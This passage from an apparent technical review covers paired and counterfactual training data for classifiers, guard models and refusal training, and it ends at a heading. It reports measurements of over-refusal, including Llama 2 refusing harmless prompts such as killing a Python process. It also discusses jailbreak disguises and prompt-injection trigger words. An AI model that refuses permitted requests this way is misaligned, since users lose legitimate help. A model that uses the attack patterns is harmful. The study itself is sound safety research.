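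Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on datasets of equal total cost, varying the price of an edited question relative to a new one. When an edited question cost 0.6 times as much as a new one, training on groups of four related questions (an original and its edits) beat training on unrelated questions by about 9 points on the BoolQ contrast set and 4.5 points on questions from MultiRC, another reading dataset, with no loss on ordinary BoolQ questions. The MultiRC test has only 260 questions, so a gain of 4.5 points is about a dozen answers. When edited and new questions cost the same, the datasets had the same number of questions, and the edited data did about as well as unrelated questions.

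| Comparison | What is matched | Result on another source |
|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and colleagues, film reviews, BERT | Amount of data | Edits better by 3.6 to 5.1 points |
| Huang and colleagues, inference | Amount of data | No difference on MNLI |
| Khashabi and colleagues, edits at 0.6 of the price | Cost | Edits better by 4.5 points |
| Khashabi and colleagues, edits at full price | Amount and cost | About equal |

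The outcome therefore depends heavily on the cost of an edit, which is uncertain. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and assumed that a new one would cost $0.60. Huang and colleagues assumed that editing and writing take about the same time, and concluded that edits collected in the usual way have no obvious value for training. Where examples already exist, as with film reviews, an edit costs more than an original. In many safety datasets, an edit costs less than an original because genuine attacks are rare. If a team cannot get more attacks, edits are useful even if they only match the performance of the same number of new examples. Khashabi and colleagues make a similar point about languages with little data.

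The price of the edits can't explain why film-review edits helped on other sources and inference edits did not, since both comparisons match only the amount of data. A difference between the tasks might explain it. Most of the sentiment edits replace evaluative words, which express the same opinion in a product review. Inference can depend on a number, a negation, a place or a relationship between people, and an edit usually shows only one of these. This explanation is a conjecture, but the idea that narrow edits cause the failure has guided much of the later work.

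### Edited hate speech

Hate speech is closer than sentiment or inference to what guard models have to detect. In *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues built a hate speech dataset in four rounds. Twenty trained annotators wrote posts meant to fool a RoBERTa classifier, the researchers retrained it on the results, and the annotators tried to fool the new version. In rounds two to four, half of the entries were edits that reversed the label of another entry. Annotators changed the target of an attack from black people to the local council, replaced hostility with affection, negated a claim, or quoted a hateful remark in order to criticize it. A different annotator checked each edit. The final dataset has 41,255 entries, about 15,000 of which are edits.

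The classifier's accuracy on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases covering 29 kinds of hateful and harmless language, rose from 60% before the first round to 95% at the end. The researchers did not train a version without the edits, so it is unclear how much the edits contributed. The classifier trained only on round one, which contained no edits, recognized 91% of the hateful cases and 67% of the harmless ones. Since 69% of the cases are hateful, its overall accuracy was about 84%, which means roughly two-thirds of the improvement came before any edit entered the training data.

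The later rounds mostly reduced false alarms, raising accuracy on harmless cases from 67% to 93%. Edits that put a harmless post beside a very similar hateful one would have this effect, but so would the other harmless posts annotators wrote in those rounds. Vidgen and colleagues add that HateCheck was not fully independent of their data, because in round two they gave annotators a list of known weaknesses similar to those HateCheck tests.

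The researchers also found that annotators left recognizable patterns in their entries. In round two, the classifier performed well when the same people had written the training and test entries, but substantially worse when the researchers held out some annotators' work. From then on, about half of each test set came from people who had written none of the training data. Many annotators had also entered templates in which only the name of a group changed. The researchers banned these templates because the classifier learned them easily.

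### More detection and more false alarms

A higher overall score can hide a change in the kinds of errors a classifier makes. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on Vidgen's hate-speech data and on an edited dataset of sexist posts. They compared training on the originals alone with training on both originals and edits. They tested the models on posts that mention women, ethnic groups or other identities, and on HateCheck.

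| Task and test | Harmless posts flagged: originals | With edits | Harmful posts missed: originals | With edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, posts with identity words | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| Sexism, posts with gendered words | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck cases about women | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |

The F1 score, averaged over harmful and harmless posts, rose in all four tests. In three of them the classifier also flagged more harmless posts. For sexism on HateCheck, the edits hardly changed the average of the two error rates (44.5% before and 45% after), so the classifier flagged more posts but was no better at telling harmful ones from harmless ones.

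The likely cause is the way people make the edits. An easy way to make "Women can't drive" harmless is to replace "women" with "beginners". The two sentences then differ only in the identity word, and a classifier can learn that this word decides the label. Sen and colleagues tested this by separating edits to identity words from more general edits, such as adding a negation. Classifiers trained only on identity-word edits had the highest false-alarm rates on HateCheck, and for hate speech, mixing both kinds of edit lowered the rate without reducing the F1 score.

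The hate-speech classifier's improvement on HateCheck fits the same explanation. With edits in its training data, it no longer flagged sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Vidgen's annotators had often replaced hostility towards a group with affection, so the classifier was trained on pairs that used the same identity word but expressed opposite attitudes.

The sexism data have a further weakness, the one-sided pairing described earlier, because only the sexist posts have edited partners.

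### Human and machine editors

Editing by hand is slow, and hateful text is unpleasant to work with. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human edits of sexist and hateful posts with edits by three programs: Polyjuice, an editing model based on GPT-2; Flan-T5, an open language model; and the ChatGPT of the time. They trained every classifier on the same amount of data and tested it on three or four other datasets as well as HateCheck.

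RoBERTa trained with human edits did worse on posts from the original source than RoBERTa trained without edits, but better on nearly all the other sources. For hate speech, human edits gave the best average on the other sources, and ChatGPT's edits were nearly as good. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits was best. Edits from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 gave poor results.

Many of the weaker programs' edits failed to change the label. Given the sentence "I do not like female engineering teachers", Polyjuice produced "I do not like female managers teachers", which is ungrammatical and just as sexist. The researchers still labelled every machine edit as the opposite of its original, because checking by hand would have taken much of the labour they wanted to save. Polyjuice's developers had reported that it leaves the label unchanged 40% to 63% of the time, depending on the task. The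 human edits had been checked by hand in the projects that produced them. The study therefore compares checked human edits with unchecked machine edits, and it can't show how ChatGPT's edits would have done after the same checks.

### Retrieving real text before editing

Edits can be too narrow even when their labels are correct. People and models often reverse a sentence's meaning by adding "not" or using an antonym, and Joshi and He (2022) found that a limited range of edits can strengthen a model's biases. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) tried to widen the range by giving the editor real text to work from.

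Their system first searches a large collection of sentences for ones that resemble the original but suggest the opposite label. For film reviews, the collection holds about 8 million sentences from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp. The search tool is a pair of BERT networks trained with a contrastive loss that pulls an original towards its human-written partner and pushes it away from paraphrases of itself. For a complaint about a boring sequel, the tool might retrieve "The most delightful trailer ever". The system then extracts the informative words from the retrieved sentences and gives them to GPT-3 with the original review, four worked examples and the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues had given their crowd workers. GPT-3 writes an edit that uses some of those words.

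Dixit and colleagues measured the effect by adding 1,700 reviews of different kinds to the full IMDb training set and training DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. The table shows its accuracy on tweets, on short film-review sentences (SST2), on Yelp reviews and on two sets of edited reviews.

| Added to the training data | Tweets | SST2 | Yelp | Expert edits | Crowd edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.3% | 84.6% | 90.0% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
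| Unedited Amazon reviews | 69.7% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 82.2% | 84.4% |
| Human edits | 75.8% | 88.2% | 91.3% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3 edits without retrieval | 75.9% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 83.4% | 86.2% |
| CORE edits | 78.1% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 84.6% | 86.4% |

CORE's edits did better than human edits on all three new sources, while human edits did better on both edited test sets. This is further evidence that scores on a test made of edits partly reflect familiarity with the editors. Retrieval added more than two points on tweets and SST2, but nothing on Yelp.

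The row for unedited reviews is a weak control. Adding 1,700 Amazon reviews to a much larger training set lowered SST2 accuracy by 11 points, which suggests a problem with those reviews and makes the edits look better by comparison.

Results for inference were again less favourable. Dixit and colleagues compared CORE's edits of MNLI items with about the same number of new, human-checked items. CORE did better on three of nine other test sets and worse on six, though the only two differences larger than a point favoured CORE. One was on HANS, which tests whether a model mistakes shared wording for agreement in meaning. The scores there were 72.6% with CORE and 70.9% with the new items. Training on GPT-3's edits without retrieval gave 64.4% on HANS, below the 68.2% with no added data, so retrieval at least prevented the harm that narrow edits can do.

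About 40% of CORE's edits had the wrong label in the samples that the researchers checked by hand. The edits still helped, which is surprising if they work by showing what decides the label. They made up only about 7% of the review data, which limits the damage from wrong labels, and their varied wording may have helped even when a pair was incorrect. Dixit and colleagues also offered the retrieved sentences to human editors for 200 inference items. The editors' changes became more diverse but also much larger, so the pairs matched less closely.

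### Results with current language models

The gains shrank as models and datasets grew. In the film-review experiments, adding edits instead of more originals raised accuracy on Yelp by 12.1 points for naive Bayes, a simple word-counting classifier, and by 4.1 points for BERT. DeBERTa, trained on the full IMDb training set, gained 1.3 points on Yelp from human edits. These experiments differ in several ways, but the pattern makes sense if better-pretrained models rely less on confounds even without edits.

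Recent work mostly uses language models to write the edits. *SALAD (2025)* finds the words that most affect the label by measuring which parts of speech matter most to accuracy. It then uses a language model to change those words and treats the edited texts as negatives in a contrastive loss.

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages (2026)* tested edits written by language models in several languages. On SIB200, a topic-classification dataset, training on these edits generally improved accuracy on human-written edits in all the languages. The gain on edited text thus persists when language models write the training edits. But the human edits were made to the same dataset, so they do not test accuracy on text from a new source, and the inference results from 2020 show that a model can improve on edited items without improving elsewhere.

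*Macro (2026)* uses Gemma3-12B as the classifier, a language model roughly 100 times the size of BERT. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy by 5.4% in relative terms on SIB200 and by 56.9% on TAXI1500, another topic dataset, which left little room for edits to improve it. Edits from the paper's own method raised accuracy slightly further on both datasets, while edits from a simpler method lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%, so the quality of the edits evidently matters. These scores come from the datasets' original test sets, so they don't measure how far the edits reduced shortcuts.

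## Paired prompts for guard models and refusal training

Guard models and chatbots can react to alarming vocabulary much as hate-speech classifiers react to identity words, and refuse harmless requests that contain it.

### Safe prompts that look unsafe

Suppose a guard blocks every prompt that contains a word from a list such as "kill", "bomb" and "poison". If 95 of 100 harmful test prompts contain a listed word, the guard catches 95% of them. Testing only on harmful prompts won't reveal the problem, because a guard that blocked everything would score perfectly. Testing on a sample of ordinary harmless traffic may not reveal it either. If only 2% of harmless prompts contain a listed word, the guard's false-positive rate (the share of harmless prompts it blocks) is 2%, even though it blocks everyone who asks how to kill a frozen program.

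*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. They fall into ten types, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech, video games and historical events. The researchers edited the safe prompts as little as possible to make 200 unsafe ones, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Most safe prompts have their own unsafe partner, but in four of the types two safe prompts share one. The team read every answer and recorded whether the model refused fully, refused partly or complied.

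| Model (2023) | Safe prompts refused, fully + partly | Unsafe prompts refused, fully + partly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% + 21.6% | 99.5% + 0.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% + 15.6% | 97.5% + 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% + 0.8% | 23.5% + 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% + 9.2% | 87.5% + 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% + 2% | 97.5% + 2% |

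Llama 2 with its original system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) handled every unsafe prompt correctly but fully answered only about 40% of the safe ones, so its pair accuracy was roughly 40%. GPT-4 refused nearly as many unsafe prompts and far fewer safe ones, so a model can refuse harmful requests without refusing that many safe ones.

Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning oversensitivity to particular words. They suspect that words like "killing" rarely had a harmless sense in Llama 2's safety training data, but they could not check because Meta has not published it. Two results suggest that vocabulary is only part of the cause. Removing the system prompt halved Llama 2's refusals of safe prompts without any change to its training. And when a user asked how to kill someone in Call of Duty, the model replied that it would not help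 with this "whether in a video game or in real life". Because the reply mentions the video game, the refusal looks more like the result of an overly broad policy than of oversensitivity to the word "kill".

The researchers suggested that training on contrastive examples might help but did not test it. XSTest is also limited to short English questions.

### Trigger words in injection detectors

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a similar test, NotInject, for prompt injection detectors. They compared how often words appear in known attacks and in ordinary prompts, and kept 113 words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". They then had GPT-4o-mini write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words. NotInject doesn't pair these sentences with unsafe ones, so they used other datasets to measure how well detectors catch attacks.

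| Detector | Harmless sentences with trigger words, passed | Other harmless prompts, passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 5.6% | 34.6% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

The middle column shows that PromptGuard, Deepset and Fmops also flagged about two-thirds or more of the other harmless prompts, so they flag too much in general, and trigger words make it worse. ProtectAI's detector shows the effect of vocabulary more clearly, because it passed 86% of harmless prompts without trigger words but only 57% of those with them. Li and Liu compare that 57% with the 50% expected from random guessing. The comparison means little because every example in the test is harmless, so a detector that never flagged anything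 would score 100%.

The bottom row is the researchers' own detector, which they later renamed PIGuard. They first trained it on about 61,000 harmless prompts and 15,700 injections. Then they gave it every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any word the detector flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged words, and the researchers added these to the data and retrained the detector from scratch.

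The detector let through 87.3% of NotInject sentences, up from 64.3%, and its attack detection rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. Continuing to train the existing detector on the new data brought the NotInject score to only 68.1%, perhaps because a bias is harder to remove than to prevent. An earlier method for reducing shortcuts did nearly as well on NotInject (86.7%) but lowered attack detection to 65.5%.

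This remedy adds harmless examples containing trigger words but no new attacks, so it is closer to the Wikipedia passages that Dixon and colleagues added for identity words than to pairing. The test also favours this remedy, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the added sentences and NotInject from random combinations of suspicious words, and the detector may partly have learned to recognize such sentences. The detector also passed more of the harmless prompts from other collections (85.7%, up from 81.4%), so familiarity doesn't explain the whole gain.

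The same experiments show that a small amount of data can create a confound. Before applying the remedy, Li and Liu added 435 generated injections to cover formats that were rare in their data, such as email and spreadsheet files. These made up about 0.6% of the training set, yet they lowered the NotInject score from 75.2% to 64.3%.

### Matching the form as well as the subject

A prompt's form can be a confound too. Jailbreaks often wrap a request in a story or a long set of special instructions. If every such prompt in the training data is harmful, a model can learn to refuse any prompt with that form, whether or not the request is harmful.

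*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 prompts with responses, designed to contrast harmful prompts with harmless ones that resemble them. It contains 50,050 plain harmful prompts, 50,050 plain harmless ones, 82,728 disguised harmful ones and 78,706 disguised harmless ones. GPT-4 wrote the plain harmless prompts to resemble unsafe ones in their keywords or subject. The disguised harmless prompts look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful. The dataset matches groups of prompts rather than individual pairs, because the harmless prompts are not edits of particular harmful ones.

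The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on about 300,000 general instructions plus different parts of WildJailbreak, then measured refusals on XSTest and on new disguised prompts of their own.

| Safety data added | XSTest: safe refused | XSTest: unsafe refused | Disguised: harmless refused | Disguised: harmful that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 79.5% | 0.8% | 71.0% |
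| All four parts | 8.8% | 86.5% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Both harmful parts | 10.0% | 88.5% | 54.4% | 0.2% |
| Both plain parts | 6.4% | 83.5% | 1.2% | 57.5% |
| Plain harmful only | 10.4% | 90.5% | 2.0% | 58.2% |

When its disguised training examples were all harmful, the model refused 54.4% of disguised harmless prompts. Adding disguised harmless examples reduced this to 1.6%. Both training sets included harmless general instructions, so the model had lacked only harmless examples in the disguised form. The addition weakened protection slightly, with successful attacks rising from 0.2% to 1.7%. However, the same method produced the training and test prompts, so these figures don't show how the model would treat harmless prompts disguised in other ways.

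The XSTest results are more modest, since the difference between 10.0% and 8.8% is three prompts. Adding plain harmless prompts to plain harmful ones lowered refusals of safe prompts from 10.4% to 6.4%, or ten prompts, but the model also refused 14 fewer of the 200 unsafe prompts. This looks like a general shift towards answering, with no clear improvement in distinguishing safe prompts from unsafe ones. The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and results may differ for current models.

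CoCoNot, a 2024 dataset by Brahman, Kumar and colleagues, extends the idea beyond dangerous requests. It includes requests that a model shouldn't simply fulfil, such as those that are incomplete or ask about something nobody can know. Its contrast set consists of similar requests that the model should answer. The researchers found that fine-tuning directly on refusals could cause over-refusal, the error that a contrast set measures.

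*Knowing What Not to Answer*, a recent benchmark for models that handle images and text, has 3,100 instances, each with three contrasting queries. The model should decline the first, the second mixes the same problem with answerable content, and the third is fully answerable. A model that declines all three is refusing indiscriminately. Fine-tuned models became much better at declining the parts they should, while largely keeping their performance on answerable tasks.

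Qi, Lyu and colleagues looked for a remedy outside the training data. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, they argue that existing methods can't keep refusals low for harmless queries and high for malicious ones at the same time. They observe that when a model over-refuses, words that would begin a helpful answer are still among the candidates for the next word but are not selected. Their method therefore intervenes while the model generates its answer.

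### A guard built from twins

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute, uses pairing on a much larger scale to train a guard model that classifies only prompts. The model has 0.8-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions. Both start from Qwen3.5 language models and are trained with ordinary cross-entropy, so the pairs can affect training only through the data.

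The developers began with a policy of 46 files, 29 on harmful subjects and 17 on everyday ones, divided into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the policy lists words that harmful and legitimate requests share, and the legitimate uses that a guard is most likely to mistake for harm. In the arson entry, for example, the shared words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the legitimate uses include forensic reports and fire-science teaching.

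A language model then writes a harmful prompt and a harmless partner, or benign twin, in a single step. Both imitate the style of a real prompt retrieved from an existing dataset. The twin keeps the subject and as much of the alarming vocabulary as possible, and only the intent is supposed to change. To change the intent, the developers use nine legitimate perspectives, including legal, historical, journalistic and forensic ones. The build stops if any harmful subcategory lacks a twin.

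Writing both prompts in a pair together avoids one kind of edit trace, because neither is an untouched original. But the nine perspectives may leave another kind. The specifications for the twins name real statutes, court cases and agencies, and take the viewpoint of a scholar or defender. If such references are more common in the harmless prompts, a guard model could learn to treat them as signs of safety. The developers also give some harmful prompts an educational pretext or a claim of authority, which should weaken this cue, but they don't report how often each kind of reference appears with each label.

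The finished dataset has 1,259,451 records. About 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful subject, and 17% are everyday prompts. The developers count 155,769 benign twins in the pool they compiled the dataset from. The 48% includes variants and translations as well as twins, so most of the dataset is not in one-to-one pairs.

The everyday prompts bring back a correlation between wording and label that complete pairing would remove. In the extreme case, a word would appear in all the harmful and close harmless prompts and in none of the everyday ones. A prompt with the word would then be unsafe 42% of the time, and a prompt without it never would be. To weaken this correlation, the developers steer the everyday prompts towards phrases that resemble harmful ones. A guard model still needs ordinary prompts to learn what most traffic looks like, so some imbalance may be acceptable.

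HaloGuard's developers also apply the same wrappers to both sides of a pair. If a harmful prompt appears inside a story or a block of code, so does its harmless counterpart, so the wrapper alone should not predict the label. They did not measure the effect, but the WildJailbreak experiment supports the choice, because leaving disguised harmless prompts out of the training data led the model to refuse more than half of them.

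### Keeping partners in one split

When dividing data into training and test sets, HaloGuard's developers keep a prompt, its twin, and all their reworded, wrapped or translated versions in the same split. Splitting individual records at random would scatter these related prompts across the sets.

Recall the two prompts "Which poison could I put in the dog's food?" and "Which poison could be in the dog's food?" Suppose the first is in the training set and its French translation is in the test set. A classifier that memorized the first prompt might label the translation correctly without having learned anything general about intent, which would inflate its test score.

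*HaloGuard 1.0* warns that putting the harmless twin in the test set instead also inflates the score, but it could easily have the opposite effect. A classifier that memorized "poison" and "the dog's food" as unsafe would wrongly label the twin unsafe. In either case, the score depends on memory of a particular topic, so it is a poor measure of how the classifier would treat new topics.

Separating partners also damages the training data, because a harmful prompt can stay in the training set without the example meant to balance it. A random split that puts 10% of records in the test set would break about 18% of pairs, and about half of those would leave the harmful prompt in training without its partner.

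Even when the data is split by unit, the same policy and procedure produced both the training and test sets, so the test set does not come from a held-out source. A guard could exploit any habit of the generating model in both sets. Outside benchmarks are therefore stronger evidence than the developers' own test split.

### What the benchmark scores support

On seven English benchmarks, the 0.8-billion-parameter guard has an average F1 score of 90.9, a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%. The next-best guard in the comparison, PolyGuard-Qwen, averages 87.0 with nearly nine times as many parameters. The developers ran the comparison themselves, and the training sources they list make it less independent than it first appears.

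| Benchmark | HaloGuard 0.8B, F1 | Best other guard, F1 | Same source listed in HaloGuard's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 83.7 | 81.0 | No |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | No |
| HarmBench | 98.7 | 100.0 | No |
| Aegis | 86.7 | 91.4 | Yes |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9 | 86.8 | Yes |
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 75.6 | Yes |
| WildGuardTest | 95.9 | 88.9 | Yes |

HaloGuard's developers used prompts from four of the seven benchmarks as style references or difficult examples. They took these only from the published training portions, so no test answers leaked, but the results on those four benchmarks don't test HaloGuard on sources that were left out of its development. Its two largest leads, on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, are among these four results. It leads on one of the other three benchmarks, by 2.7 points. Two of those three, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only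 harmful prompts, so they can't measure over-refusal.

Familiarity with the source is unlikely to explain HaloGuard's whole lead on WildGuardTest, because some competitors have the same advantage. WildGuard, the guard model published with that benchmark, scores 88.9 on it, seven points below HaloGuard.

The developers argue that many of the remaining errors are labeling mistakes in the benchmarks. They reviewed 1,420 errors and attributed 51.5% to wrong labels, such as a harmful label on "Write a plan for world domination". After correction, the smaller guard's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%. But they judged the labels by their own policy and reviewed only cases where the guard disagreed with the benchmark, so cases where both were wrong still counted as correct. The review is more convincing about false alarms, because the developers attributed 97% of those they examined to the guard.

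These results don't isolate the effect of the twins, because *HaloGuard 1.0* reports no experiment in which the developers trained the same model without them or replaced them with an equal number of unpaired harmless prompts. HaloGuard also differs from its competitors in its base model, policy, style examples, wrappers and separate decision threshold for each category, and any of these could have produced the gain. The results show that a guard trained on paired data can perform well, and they are compatible with the idea that pairing helps.

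The larger version's false-positive rate is also inconsistent, at 3.5% in one table and 4.7% in another, so it is unclear whether the extra parameters reduced false alarms.

### When a script looks unsafe

HaloGuard's clearest evidence of shortcut learning comes from an early failure on translated prompts. A version trained mainly on English missed many more harmful prompts when they were translated. The developers responded by translating only the harmful prompts. Nearly all the training examples in non-Latin scripts were then unsafe, so the guard learned to treat the script itself as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with almost complete confidence.

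This is one-sided pairing, with the pairs made by translation instead of editing. A harmful prompt and its translation have the same label, so training on both should teach a guard model to ignore language. But because the training data had no translated harmless prompts, the model learned to classify prompts by their language.

The developers then translated harmful prompts and their benign twins together into 46 languages. At first, this created a new imbalance. Translated benign records dominated the pool, and the guard missed more harmful prompts in English. The developers corrected this by limiting the number of translations.

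Quality checks could have brought the shortcut back in reverse, by removing so many harmful prompts from a language that the language itself signaled a harmless prompt. Language models sometimes refuse to translate harmful text, which removes 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in a typical language. The developers also used a second model to confirm that each harmful translation kept its meaning. In a trial with Amharic, that model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, found accurate. If the developers had kept this check for Amharic, nearly every Amharic prompt would have been harmless. They switched it off for several African languages.

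They tested the result on PolyGuardPrompts, a set of prompts in 17 languages that another team made partly by translating WildGuard's English data. The first three columns of percentages below come from that test, and the last column comes from HaloGuard's training set.

| Language group | False positives, 0.8B | Missed harm, 0.8B | False positives, 4B | Harmful share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
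| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 45.4% |
| European / Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 26.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 25.4% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 27.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 30.1% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 28.7% |

On this test, the false-positive rates for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic are almost level with the English rate of 22.1%. A general rule that non-Latin scripts are unsafe would have raised all four rates, so the guard no longer seems to follow such a rule. The developers conclude that every other group is much worse than English, but they compare the groups' rates with the 4.3% from the English benchmarks, which is less fair than comparing rates from the same test.

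On the English prompts, the guard's false-positive rate is about five times as high as on the seven benchmarks, while it misses almost no harmful prompts. Either a threshold that flags more prompts or a set of harmless prompts that are unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones would produce both results. An operator should not expect the 4.3% rate to carry over to other traffic.

The severe failures were also measured in only two languages, because PolyGuardPrompts has one Indic language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai. The 68.5% and 62.7% describe those languages, and the guard's performance in Tamil or Vietnamese is unknown. The guard also misses more harm in Hindi and Thai than in the benchmark's other languages. A stricter threshold alone would reduce misses, so the guard must be worse at separating safe from unsafe prompts in Hindi and Thai.

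*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the problem to the training data, stating that the Indic and Southeast Asian groups have the smallest shares of harmful prompts. But the developers' own figures show smaller shares for the European, Arabic-script and East Asian groups, which have far fewer false positives. A shortage of harmful examples would also be more likely to make a guard too lenient than too strict. The amount of data is not an obvious cause either, since the Indic and Southeast Asian groups average about as much per language as the European group.

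Another possible explanation, which nobody has tested on this guard, is that the base model may understand Hindi and Thai less well than Chinese or Spanish. Under the noisy-feature model of Kaushik and colleagues, training would then give alarming words more weight in Hindi and Thai. The larger version's lower false-positive rates fit this explanation, although they remain above 50%.

Translation may also have erased the differences within some pairs. A harmless prompt can differ only slightly in phrasing from its harmful twin, and if the two become nearly identical in Hindi, the guard receives opposite labels for what looks like the same request. The developers checked whether harmful prompts kept their intent in translation but did not check the harmless ones, because they reasoned that a softened harmless request is still harmless. However, a translation could also make a harmless request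 sound worse.

The guard could also still be using a shortcut specific to the Devanagari or Thai script. Testing it on plain sentences about the weather in both languages would help tell these explanations apart. If the guard flags them, it is reacting to the script or language, but if it passes them and flags only questions with alarming words, the problem is in how it classifies intent. The developers report no such test and no false-positive rates from before the change, so how much translating both sides helped is unknown.

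## Paired images for recognizing unsafe content

Unlike a text filter, a model that judges pictures often has a second input, either a caption or a user's question. The model can use this text as a shortcut and ignore the picture. Researchers built paired images to counter this problem before anyone used them to train safety filters.

### One question, two pictures

VQA (visual question answering) is a dataset of questions about photographs. In its first version, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". A model could get 87% of the questions that began "Do you see a" right by always answering "yes", without using the photograph. The question writers could see the photographs, so they tended to ask about things that were there.

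In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) gave most questions in a visual question-answering dataset a second photograph with a different answer. A worker saw 24 photographs similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer changed. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph. Both photographs are unedited, so neither contains traces of editing. But they match less closely than in an edited pair, because two photographs of kitchens, for example, differ in much more than the detail relevant to the question. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, and in about 9% of cases the new photograph turned out to have the same answer as the original.

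A question-only model can't be right about both photographs when the answers differ. The researchers compared one with MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA competition:

| Training data | Test data | Question only | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.2% | 60.4% |
| Original | Balanced | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| Balanced, same size | Balanced | 41.5% | 56.1% |
| Balanced, about twice the size | Balanced | 43.0% | 59.1% |

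With the amount of data held constant, training on pairs raised MCB's accuracy by 1.9 points but barely changed the question-only model's, so MCB's gain probably came from better use of the pictures. MCB improved by 4.5 points on yes-or-no questions and 3.1 points on questions about numbers, but became slightly less accurate on the rest. Doubling the data raised its overall accuracy by another 3.1 points.

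The pairs also show how much the models still relied on the question after retraining. HieCoAtt, another model from the same period, answered correctly for both photographs in 13.5% of pairs when trained on the original data and in 17.7% when trained on the balanced data. The share of pairs in which it gave the same answer for both photographs fell from 59.9% to 49.4%. Goyal and colleagues tested the retrained models only on data they had balanced in the same way, so their results don't show whether the improvement extends to other datasets.

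### Memes with harmless partners

A meme can be hateful even when its picture and caption are each harmless. "Love the way you smell today" is a compliment over a picture of roses and an insult over a picture of a skunk. For *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) built a dataset of 10,000 memes to test whether classifiers could combine picture and caption.

Annotators rebuilt memes from social media with a single tool and licensed stock photographs, which removed some differences in style between sources. For each hateful meme, they looked for a replacement picture and a replacement caption that would each make it harmless. The researchers call these harmless versions "benign confounders", and they are the safe members of what this report calls label-changing pairs. The work took an average of 27 minutes per meme in the final dataset.

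On a test set with equal numbers of hateful and harmless memes, the best picture-only classifier was 52.7% accurate, close to guessing. A caption-only classifier reached 62.8%, and the best classifier using both picture and caption reached 69.5%. Trained annotators reached 84.7%.

A caption-only classifier could still do well despite the pairs. In the test set, 40% of memes are hateful only through the combination of picture and caption, and 20% pair a hateful meme's caption with a harmless picture. A classifier that flagged every caption used in a hateful meme would be wrong about that 20% but could be right about the rest, scoring 80% without seeing a picture. The low caption-only score shows how hard the captions were for a 2020 classifier, and a stronger text model might do better without learning to use the pictures.

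The pairing is also one-sided, because annotators made partners only for hateful memes. The replacement captions may also show signs of editing. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) points out that most of the harmless ones only describe the picture. A classifier could learn to label plain descriptions as harmless from the text alone.

Later tests suggest that a classifier trained on this dataset relies little on pictures. In *Text or Image?*, Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024) took 100 hateful memes of public figures and made two harmless versions of each. In one they replaced the person in the picture, and in the other they changed the caption using Polyjuice, the editing program from the hate-speech experiments. A classifier trained on Hateful Memes had an F1 score of 0.75 on the memes with new captions but only 0.43 on those with new pictures.

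One possible reason is that the classifier memorized some of the original captions in training, since Aggarwal and colleagues drew on Hateful Memes for these tests. But a classifier trained on a separate collection of misogynistic memes had a similar gap, with scores of 0.39 and 0.17. The gap was only 0.03 for a classifier trained on memes about Covid-19 and American elections. The classifiers' design may also have contributed. They processed the text and the picture in separate networks and combined the results only at the end, which makes it hard to learn that a caption means different things with different pictures.

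### How SafetyPairs makes a pair

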